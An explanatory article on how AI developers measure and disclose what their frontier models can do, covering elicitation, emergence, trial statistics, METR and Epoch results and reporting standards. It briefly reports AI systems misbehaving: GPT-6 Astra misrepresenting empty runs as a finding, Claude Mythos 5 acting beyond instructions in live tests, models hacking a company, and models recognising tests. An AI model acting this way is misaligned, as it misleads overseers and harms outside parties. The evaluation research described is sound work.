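# Transparency about what AI developers know and do not know about their models' capabilities

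## Why a developer may not know what its own model can do

Transparency about AI capabilities means that companies that build advanced AI models tell governments, rival companies, customers or the public what those models can do, how the companies tested them and which questions the tests left open. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train models among the most capable of their time. Few outsiders see such a model before its release, and some of its possible abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make a weapon, could do serious harm. No developer has a full list of what its model can do, so transparency is not only a question of how much to publish and to whom.

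### Training produces abilities, testing finds them

Developers can't find out what a language model does by rereading its instructions, as programmers can with an ordinary program, because nobody writes a model that way. It is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of development. In pre-training, an algorithm runs the network over billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound and adjusts the weights when the outputs are wrong. In post-training, the developer refines the network on selected examples, or rewards it for correct answers to problems in subjects like mathematics. Finally, the developer adds tools and surrounding software. Engineers don't enter abilities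 at any of these stages. The network's abilities are stored as numbers in the weights, and researchers still poorly understand how those numbers produce behaviour. The developer therefore has to learn what the model can do much like an outsider would, by giving it tasks and looking at the results.

A capability is something a model can do under some realistic set of prompts, tools and computing budget, whether or not anyone has yet seen it do so. A model can therefore have a capability that its developer doesn't know about. A capability evaluation tests whether, and how reliably, a model can do a given kind of task. Its result depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model's best performance through prompts, tools, further training or repeated attempts. Capability uncertainty is the range of abilities the model may still have, given the evidence so far.

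A case at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, shows how much elicitation can matter. Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Nearly four months later, its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described results that researchers had since obtained with the model. One researcher had set it to improve on the best known attacks against shortened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The first runs ended with messages that there was nothing easy to find. The researcher replied that models tend to treat the problem as impossible and need a good amount of prompting, then moved the target to a harder version and, over the following days, sent three more messages of encouragement containing no mathematics. The model eventually produced an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, at a cost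 of roughly $100,000, though the attack does not break the full cipher. A tester who had stopped after the first runs would have wrongly concluded that the model could not improve on the known attacks. Even after the model succeeded, two researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence that the method was correct.

### Four kinds of information

Facts about a model's capabilities fall into four kinds: those the developer knows and shares, those it knows and withholds, those it knows it is missing, and those it doesn't know it is missing. Disclosure rules affect each kind differently.

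Claude Mythos Preview is an example of a developer sharing what it knows about its model's capabilities. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw, 181 times. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had done so twice in several hundred attempts. These figures were public on the day of the announcement. They also do not rest on the developer's word alone, since the AI Security Institute, a British government body, found an improvement over earlier models in its own tests, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

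The same Anthropic publication also shows a developer withholding what it knows. Carlini and colleagues gave no details of more than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found, because the software's maintainers had not yet patched them. For some of these flaws, they published a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, so that readers can later check that the finding existed at the time. In a more serious case in December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their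 methods. A developer can therefore withhold knowledge from the public while sharing it with government officials, as both companies did with these weaknesses before the joint statement.

A known unknown is a capability question that the developer has identified but not answered. In 2025 several companies tested whether their new models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the tests could not rule this out, and the companies released the models with additional safeguards. Such a result leaves the question open. Developers also report how uncertain they are, for example in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's test results, known limits and safeguards. In a 2026 system card, Anthropic described one judgment as "much less clear" than for previous models, in a passage on how far its Mythos 5 model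 could help threat actors.

An unknown unknown is a capability that nobody has thought to test for. Nobody can name a current example, since naming one would turn it into a known unknown, but there are past ones. OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) list two abilities of GPT-3 that depend on prompting methods published only in 2022. One of these methods gets the model to reason through a problem in steps without any worked example. For two years, a much-studied model had a skill that its published evaluations did not cover. The same researchers wrote that "we likely do not know the full scope" of the tasks that language models can perform when given a few examples.

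A disclosure rule can get withheld knowledge to people who should have it, and can require a developer to list its known unknowns, along with what it tried and what it left untried. It cannot reveal capabilities that nobody suspects. Finding those requires more people to look for them. As Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) explained in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a language model accepts any input on any subject, so a whole area of competence can stay hidden until someone happens to supply an input that calls on it. A test team tries only the inputs that occur to it, and working longer helps only so far because its blind spots stay the same. When the makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, the players found that the right inputs would get it to discuss any topic.

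Wider use inside the company can also reveal behaviours that earlier testing missed. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic put Mythos Preview through a 24-hour review before broader internal deployment, and the most concerning behaviours appeared only after that deployment. Disclosure still helps indirectly, because outsiders who know what the developer has tested can focus on what it has not.

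### From model cards to the dispute over sudden skills

Written disclosure about models began with a simpler kind of system, face recognition. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial systems failed to detect her face, and she and her collaborators later showed that products already in use made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, took this as evidence that buyers and users had no way to learn a model's weaknesses in advance. They proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with each model, listing its intended uses, the uses it does not suit, the test data, and results for separate groups of people and combinations of groups.

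"Model Cards for Model Reporting" uses a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments as its worked examples. Each does one job known to its designer, so a short card can cover most of what matters. A general-purpose model has no such list of jobs, which makes it difficult to write system cards for frontier models. Work from 2022 and 2023 describes the extent of this difficulty.

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic observed that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, falls along a smooth, very predictable curve as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Particular skills did not follow the curve. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1 percent of the time, while the 13-billion version reached 8 percent and the 175-billion version 80 percent. The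 researchers compared this with weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than any one day. A company could thus know roughly how much better its next model would be overall without knowing which new skills it would have.

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one of their cases, a developer misread its own model. Even at full size, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meaning called Word in Context, and its developer suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault. Google's later model PaLM, which had the same general design but 540 billion parameters, beat chance without the changes GPT-3's developer had proposed.

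In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came mostly from the way researchers kept score. Their reasoning is short. Suppose that loss falls smoothly with the number of parameters $N$, as $(N/c)^{\alpha}$ with $c$ positive and $\alpha$ negative. The probability that the model gets a single token (a word fragment or digit) right is then

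$$p = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right),$$

which rises smoothly too. If an answer has $L$ tokens and the grader accepts only a perfect one, the score is about $p^L$, on the simplifying assumption that errors are independent. Take five tokens. As $p$ goes from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from 3 percent to 33 to 77, which on a chart looks like a skill switching on. Count wrong tokens instead, $L(1-p)$, and the same three models make 2.5 errors, then 1, then 0.25.

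On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing. Small test sets also made gains look sudden, because a hundred questions are too few to measure a success rate of one in a thousand. With more questions, even the small GPT-3 models scored above chance at arithmetic. Wei and colleagues had already conceded that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains, but pointed out that jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks, where partial credit is not at issue. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that multiple-choice grading is also all-or-nothing. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models by the probability given to the right option, the jumps they examined disappeared.

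Quanta Magazine reported in February 2024 that other scientists thought the paper had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gave a counterexample, a retrieval task that, at a given difficulty, a network cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, whatever the metric. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), found that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

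Even if abilities improve smoothly with scale, a developer may not know what its model can do. Somebody has to choose a task beforehand and measure it on smaller models to forecast performance from a smooth curve, so nobody can forecast a skill they haven't thought of. Success in practice is also often all-or-nothing, since an exploit with four of its five parts right still fails to break into the machine. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that other studies use "emergent" more loosely, to mean an ability for which nobody explicitly trained the model. Such an ability can surprise a developer even if it improves smoothly. Carlini and colleagues say the hacking skills of Mythos Preview are emergent in this sense, and attribute them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

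### Who holds the evidence and who bears the risk

A developer's knowledge of its own model is incomplete, but it far exceeds anyone else's. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes an "information deficit" between industry and government. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas and lists testing before release among the subjects on which information is scarce. Companies have commercial reasons to keep such information to themselves.

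Much of the risk falls on people outside the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI models inadvertently hacked another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. The basic argument for sharing is that people cannot guard against an ability they have not heard of, and the developer that knows about it does not bear all the resulting harm. Kolt and colleagues expect three gains from reporting: wider awareness of risks, better safety practice among developers who can learn from and check one another, and enough information for governments to regulate sensibly. The improvement in safety practice depends partly on pressure, since a company that must report its safety tests has less to gain from rushing them.

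The mismatch is a reason to inform those who can act on the information, but not to publish everything. In the cryptography case, publishing the methods would expose the people whom disclosure is supposed to protect.

Governments also face a timing problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects accumulates slowly. Acting too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Even a reasonable conclusion can become outdated within weeks. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, so a legislator could reasonably have concluded that defenders had the advantage for now. The Mythos Preview results, which the company published on 7 April, cast doubt on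 that conclusion.

Disclosure is one response, because it produces evidence without waiting for harm to occur. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) interprets California's frontier AI law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. A reporting requirement is also an early intervention and can be badly designed, but it is easier to undo than a ban, and even a badly designed one produces records. The quality of those records depends on the underlying tests. The companies also have much of the expertise needed to judge that quality, so GovAI wants government bodies to be able to verify what the companies report.

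## How to measure a capability and the uncertainty around it

The same model can look harmless or dangerous depending on which tasks testers give it, how hard they try to get good results and how many attempts they allow. A careful tester follows six steps: name the harm or task of concern, choose test tasks, decide how hard to work at getting the model's best performance, run repeated trials, compare the results with those of skilled humans, and state a range. Mistakes in the early steps carry through to the final figure, and often can't be detected from it. Many of the examples below come from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models and publishes its procedure and data.

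### Naming the harm and choosing the tasks

The claim that a model is "dangerous in biology" is too vague to test unless it specifies who might do what with the model's help, and what that person could do without it. Developers make more specific claims in their safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities they test for and how they will respond. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these frameworks. Nine contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. The most common concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. OpenAI's "high" threshold for biology and chemistry, for instance, defines the person, the act and the baseline. A model crosses it if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021.

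A threshold of "meaningful" help doesn't specify how much help counts. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds like this because they leave room for judgment while the science is young, but two companies could reach opposite conclusions from identical results. The policies of xAI and Magic rely more on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. Outsiders can check a score more easily than a judgment, but someone still has to argue that a given score corresponds to a given danger. If a developer publishes scores and a verdict without explaining how they are connected, this step has probably gone wrong. The simplest protection is for the developer to write down, before testing, which result would count as crossing the threshold.

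The next step is to find tasks that stand in for the harm. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the suite that METR used until autumn 2026, which had 228 tasks, such as implementing a function or training a classifier. Each task came with written instructions and a program that scored the answer. METR made the tasks self-contained, so that neither people nor models needed background knowledge of a project. This format keeps the comparison fair and the scoring easy, but much real work doesn't fit it.

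Tasks can also be faulty. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviews other people's benchmarks. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported the results of eight reviews. Epoch verified one benchmark, judged three flawed and could not reach a verdict on the other four because their makers had released too little information. Even a sound benchmark becomes less useful if developers train their models to do well on it. A model that does much better on a public benchmark than on new, unpublished tasks of the same kind has probably had such training, which is one reason METR keeps some of its tasks private.

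### Setting the elicitation effort

As the attack on shortened AES showed, a model can fail at first and succeed after a few days of encouragement. Testers therefore need to set a level of effort and record it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a routine for this. METR first connects the model to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and feeds the results of its actions back to it. Testers try out scaffolds on a small development set of tasks and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability before they run the larger test set. Keeping the sets separate stops testers from tuning their set-up to the tasks they will count.

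After the runs, METR checks whether the model had a large enough token budget. A model that runs out of tokens partway through will fail a task it could have finished, which tends to make it look weaker than it is. Human reviewers also examine suspicious passes, in which the model may have exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Counting such exploits as successes would make the model look stronger than it is.

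Weak elicitation looks the same as lack of ability in the final score. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set the token budget so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Anyone who read the individual runs would have noticed the empty answers. Other signs of weak elicitation are tool errors, refusals, and scores that keep rising as the budget grows, which means that the tester has not yet reached the model's limit.

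The right amount of effort depends on whom the developer is worried about. A test that allows a few dollars of computing per run gives some evidence of what casual users could do with the model, but not of what a criminal group or a government could do with $100,000, roughly what the AES result cost. Seven of the twelve safety frameworks that METR compared included a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities. Without a record of the effort, readers can conclude only from a low score that the model can do at least that much.

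### Running repeated trials

A language model chooses its output partly at random, so it may succeed on one run and fail on the next with the same prompt. METR runs each task six times, or about 1,000 runs per model. In theory this takes about a day, but the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks and some tasks need repair.

The result that developers most like to report, no successes at all, is also the easiest to overread. Suppose that a model fails in all $n$ attempts at something dangerous. If its true success rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the probability of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

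$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For $n = 20$ the bound is about 14 percent, so twenty failures in a row are compatible with a model that succeeds one time in eight. For $n = 100$ the bound is about 3 percent. Dividing three by the number of trials, a shortcut called the rule of three, gives nearly the same answers.

Ruling out rare events takes far more trials than most test sets contain. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this reasoning to tests that try to provoke harmful outputs. If a model produces a harmful output once in a thousand prompts, a set of 313 prompts has a 73 percent chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to below 5 percent takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest set in the comparison had 2,100.

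A small success rate matters more when the user can try again. A model that succeeds on 5 percent of attempts fails 50 times in a row with probability $0.95^{50}$, or about 8 percent, so a user who makes 50 attempts has about a 92 percent chance of at least one success. A tester who makes only 20 attempts would record a success rate of zero with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 percent, even though the same model would very probably succeed at least once for the user who makes 50.

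Putting the two formulas together gives a bound on what a persistent user might achieve. After $n$ failures and no successes, the upper bound on the chance of at least one success in $k$ new attempts is

$$1 - 0.05^{k/n}.$$

After 100 failures, the upper bound on the chance of at least one success is 78 percent for 50 new attempts and 95 percent for 100. A tester can therefore conclude very little about whether people who try more often than the tester did will succeed. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for whole benchmarks. As long as some problems remain unsolved, the upper bound on success over a much larger number of attempts stays close to 100 percent.

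Both worked examples assume that attempts are independent and that the success rate stays the same. The upper bound also assumes that the test attempts resemble the ones that matter, with the same model, similar tasks and comparable prompts, tools and budget. If the tester elicited the model poorly, the bound applies only to similarly poor use of the model. The 92 percent figure applies to a real attack only if the attacker can tell which of the 50 attempts worked and if failed attempts have minor consequences for the attacker. An attacker can see whether an exploit gave access to a machine, but someone guessing at a recipe for a poison may have no safe way to find out which version is right.

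Independence is often the weakest of these assumptions. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In an extreme case, a model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the other nineteen, so its average success rate is 5 percent. If attempts were independent, it would have a 92 percent chance of solving a randomly chosen task at least once in 50 attempts, but its actual chance is 5 percent. The same problem affects scores of zero. Twenty failures on one task are weak evidence about other tasks, so they are a poor substitute for one run on each of twenty tasks. Developers that publish results for each task, as well as the average, let readers see whether successes are spread across tasks or concentrated in a few.

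Published zeros are difficult to compare for this reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results in developers' own documents. The OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's figure was a count of tasks, with 30 attempts at each. In the report on Google's Gemini, a challenge counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded, and the number of attempts varied from 5 to 30 with the challenge's complexity. None of these counts can simply be used as $n$ in the formula. A "0%" reported without the number of trials is even harder to interpret, because it may be a small rate rounded to zero.

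Error bars can mislead when every observation is zero. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that two common ways of calculating them, the bootstrap and Student's interval, can then give a range from zero to zero. A reader may take that for perfect certainty when the method has failed. The exact formula above avoids this problem.

### Comparing the model with skilled humans

A success rate of 60 percent means little to readers who don't know how hard the tasks are. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and resources as the model. It then defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded.

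Each task typically has only about four human attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR had no valid human completion time for 29 percent of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. The people who attempt a task are also new to it, so METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would need less time.

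Leaving out failed human attempts also distorts the measurement. If three of four professionals give up on a task and the fourth finishes in an hour, calling it a one-hour task makes it look easier than it is. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, the estimates of what models can do rose by 28 to 47 percent, so leaving out the failures had made the models look less capable.

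For misuse, the more useful test compares people who have the model with similar people who do not. Testers call this an uplift trial. Anthropic ran such trials with novices when it assessed whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help with biological weapons. The participants' skills need to match those of the people named in the first step, and they need enough time to learn to use the model. Experts may gain little from a model that would help novices a lot, and novices who have only one afternoon may gain nothing. Readers can't judge whether the participants were suitable unless the developer describes them.

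### Stating a range

METR combines the results of the runs and the human times into a single figure, the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model is expected to complete in half of its attempts. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can run on its own. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

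To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In the original method, the probability $p(t)$ of success on a task that takes a human time $t$ follows

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t,$$

where $\alpha$ reflects the model's general ability and $\beta$ how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At 50 percent the left side is zero, so the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. The 80 percent horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter.

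The error ranges are wide. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites METR's data file, which gives Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, a 50 percent horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95 percent range from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. A developer that reported only "4.9 hours" would hide the possibility that the model handles tasks twice as long. The range would be wider still if it allowed for the limited human data. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14 percent, and that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

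The success rate to report depends on how the model will be used. An employer who wants to delegate work without checking it needs to know what the model does reliably, so even 80 percent may be too low. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. Someone planning an attack may be content with 5 percent if failures have little consequence and the attempts are close to independent. A 50 percent horizon therefore overstates what the employer can delegate and may understate what the attacker can eventually achieve.

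### Four sources of uncertainty

A statistical range like the one for Claude Opus 4.5 mainly covers sampling error, the chance variation from which tasks and runs happened to be in the test. Weak elicitation, tests unlike real work, and saturated tests (where the best models already pass nearly everything) can each move the result well outside that range.

| Source of uncertainty | Usual effect on the result | What reduces it |
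|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Too high or too low, by chance | More tasks, and more runs of each |
| Weak elicitation | Too low | Better prompts and tools, larger budgets, further training |
| Tests unlike real work | Often too high for everyday work | Tasks from real work, with grading by people who do that work |
| Saturated tests | Strong models look alike, and the upper limit is unknown | Harder tasks |

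Running the same test more times reduces only sampling error, so a developer could run a bad test ten thousand times and report a very narrow range around the wrong answer.

### Saturation and METR's results of November 2026

Models can quickly outgrow a benchmark, as happened with METR's tests. Most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A larger suite followed in January 2026, but METR (2026) acknowledged that even this one had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. When a model passes almost everything, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 percent is near or beyond that of the longest tasks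 in the suite. The estimate then depends on a handful of failures and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's largely software-based tasks, horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in a year, and a figure for the best available model is too low by a factor of about three after six months. A government that receives a capability report once a year would be using badly outdated figures for most of the year.

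The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, it changed by less than 10 percent under every variation. This is because an error that makes every task look 30 percent shorter than it is lowers all the horizons in the same proportion, which does not change the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would affect the growth rate. For example, if METR hired stronger professionals for the harder tasks, the true doubling time could differ from the estimate. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

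The meaning of a doubling is less clear. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult METR's earlier tasks were for AI models and compared this with how long the tasks took people. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that took people about 2 minutes and tasks that took about 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their finding is a reason not to read equal steps on METR's chart as equal gains in ability.

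METR also included work that a program can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues nonetheless found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled humans whom METR had tested, so the human comparison is close to saturation for this kind of work.

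### Real work and Epoch's results of November 2026

Epoch AI also publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one score per model, which is convenient but can hide large differences. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee broke down the scores of two nearly level models, GPT-6 Astra (166) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (164). GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. A buyer who chose a programming assistant by the overall index alone would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

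Epoch tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Graders scored the results against a list of what Epoch would expect from an employee, and a score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In the October 2026 round of 11 tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both averaged 65 percent. Hong and colleagues stress that Epoch would reject work at this level or send it back for revision if a person had submitted it. The remaining 35 percent may also be harder to achieve. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could carry out.

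A month later, the successors of these two models were roughly level on Epoch's index but far apart on its real tasks. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which is a concern for any developer that uses models to grade its tests.

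The 17-point gap has sampling error of its own. With 11 equally weighted tasks, as in the October round, failing one task completely instead of succeeding completely would move the average by nine points, so two tasks could account for the whole gap. The standard also comes from a single organisation. Still, the result does show that similar scores on an index are weak evidence of similar performance in a particular job. A developer that knows how its customers will use a model should test it on that work.

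Data from inside AI companies suggest a much larger gap between benchmarks and practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI with time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred these horizons from Epoch's index instead of METR's direct measurements, and the companies' work differs from METR's tasks, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Still, the gap is much wider than the error ranges around METR's estimates. The comparison also shows the value of developers' internal data, which outsiders can't produce because only the developer sees how its models perform in its own daily work.

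Tests also differ from real use in that models often recognise when they are being tested, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the results (AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

A model that does poorly on real work may still be dangerous. Epoch's standard is demanding because an employer needs output that is right in every respect, nearly every time, whereas someone looking for a single working exploit can discard dozens of failures and ignore bad writing, clutter and weak judgment. A model may be years from replacing an analyst and already be able to do serious harm when used by a patient attacker, so a developer needs separate tests, with separate standards of success, for usefulness and for danger.

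## How to report results together with what remains unknown

A capability report should give people who did not run the tests enough information to decide, for example, whether to buy the model, patch a network sooner or ask the developer for another test. They need to know which version of the model the developer tested and on which tasks, how hard the testers tried, how many trials they ran, how wide the reported range is and how well skilled people did on the same tasks. They also need to know what the developer did not test and what result would have changed its conclusion, because scores don't include either.

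### How a missing detail misleads

Even a model's name can be ambiguous. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5.2 has looser ones and is open only to organisations that apply. If Fable refuses a task, its refusal is weak evidence of what the model could do for someone who gets around the safeguards. Developers mix up versions too. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic corrected several charts that had named Mythos instead of Fable. It also corrected its report of the effort setting at which Fable 5 had done best on one test.

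The format of a test can hide progress. OpenAI's April 2025 report on its o3 model included results from a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that OpenAI asked the model for one correct option per question, and that o3 scored 59 percent, the same as its predecessor o1. The test's makers later recommended a harder format, in which the model must pick out every correct option. In that format, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI stated which format it used, but to interpret the scores, a reader would also have needed to know that the easier format might be saturated.

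Readers can miss a danger in the same way when a report leaves out human scores. In June 2025 Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six chemistry and biology tests. Readers could see that the model had improved, but not whether it had become good. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

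Readers can estimate a result's uncertainty and judge where it applies if a report gives both the count and the test conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond its instructions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs. The AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases were off. Readers can calculate a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 35 percent from the count, if the runs were independent. They can also tell from the conditions that the figure does not describe the product the public uses.

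METR (2026) also stated the limits of its work on Claude Opus 5.5. It had access to the model for ten business days, used five tasks and tried to answer two questions, both about whether AI was dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic. METR added that it had neither checked whether the model crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies nor assessed the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. Without these two caveats, a reader might take METR's involvement as general approval of the model.

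### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to turn these needs into a checklist, and it draws on consultations with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The standard covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities and has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat the test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, elicitation, the model's results, the comparison with humans or another baseline, and the interpretation. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a whole point for meeting the fuller version.

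To meet the minimum standard on elicitation, for example, a report must list the methods used, including how the testers prompted the model and which tools they gave it. For full credit, it must also give the limits on time and tokens and, if possible, sample prompts. STREAM also covers how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant, and how much better the model might get in the next three to six months as people find new ways to use it.

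The most demanding criteria concern interpretation. A developer should say which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a capability, and whether it fixed those scores before the test. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60 percent, the level of a human novice, would be strong evidence against expert troubleshooting skill, while a higher score would only call for more testing. The developer treats the two results differently because the test is easier than real laboratory work, which makes failing it much stronger evidence than passing it.

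STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a developer can earn full credit for a poor test if it describes the test well enough for outsiders to see that it is poor. A developer can also withhold dangerous details without losing credit if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. McCaslin and colleagues expect much of the standard to also apply to cybersecurity, but they did not write this version for uplift trials or open-ended attempts to provoke harmful outputs.

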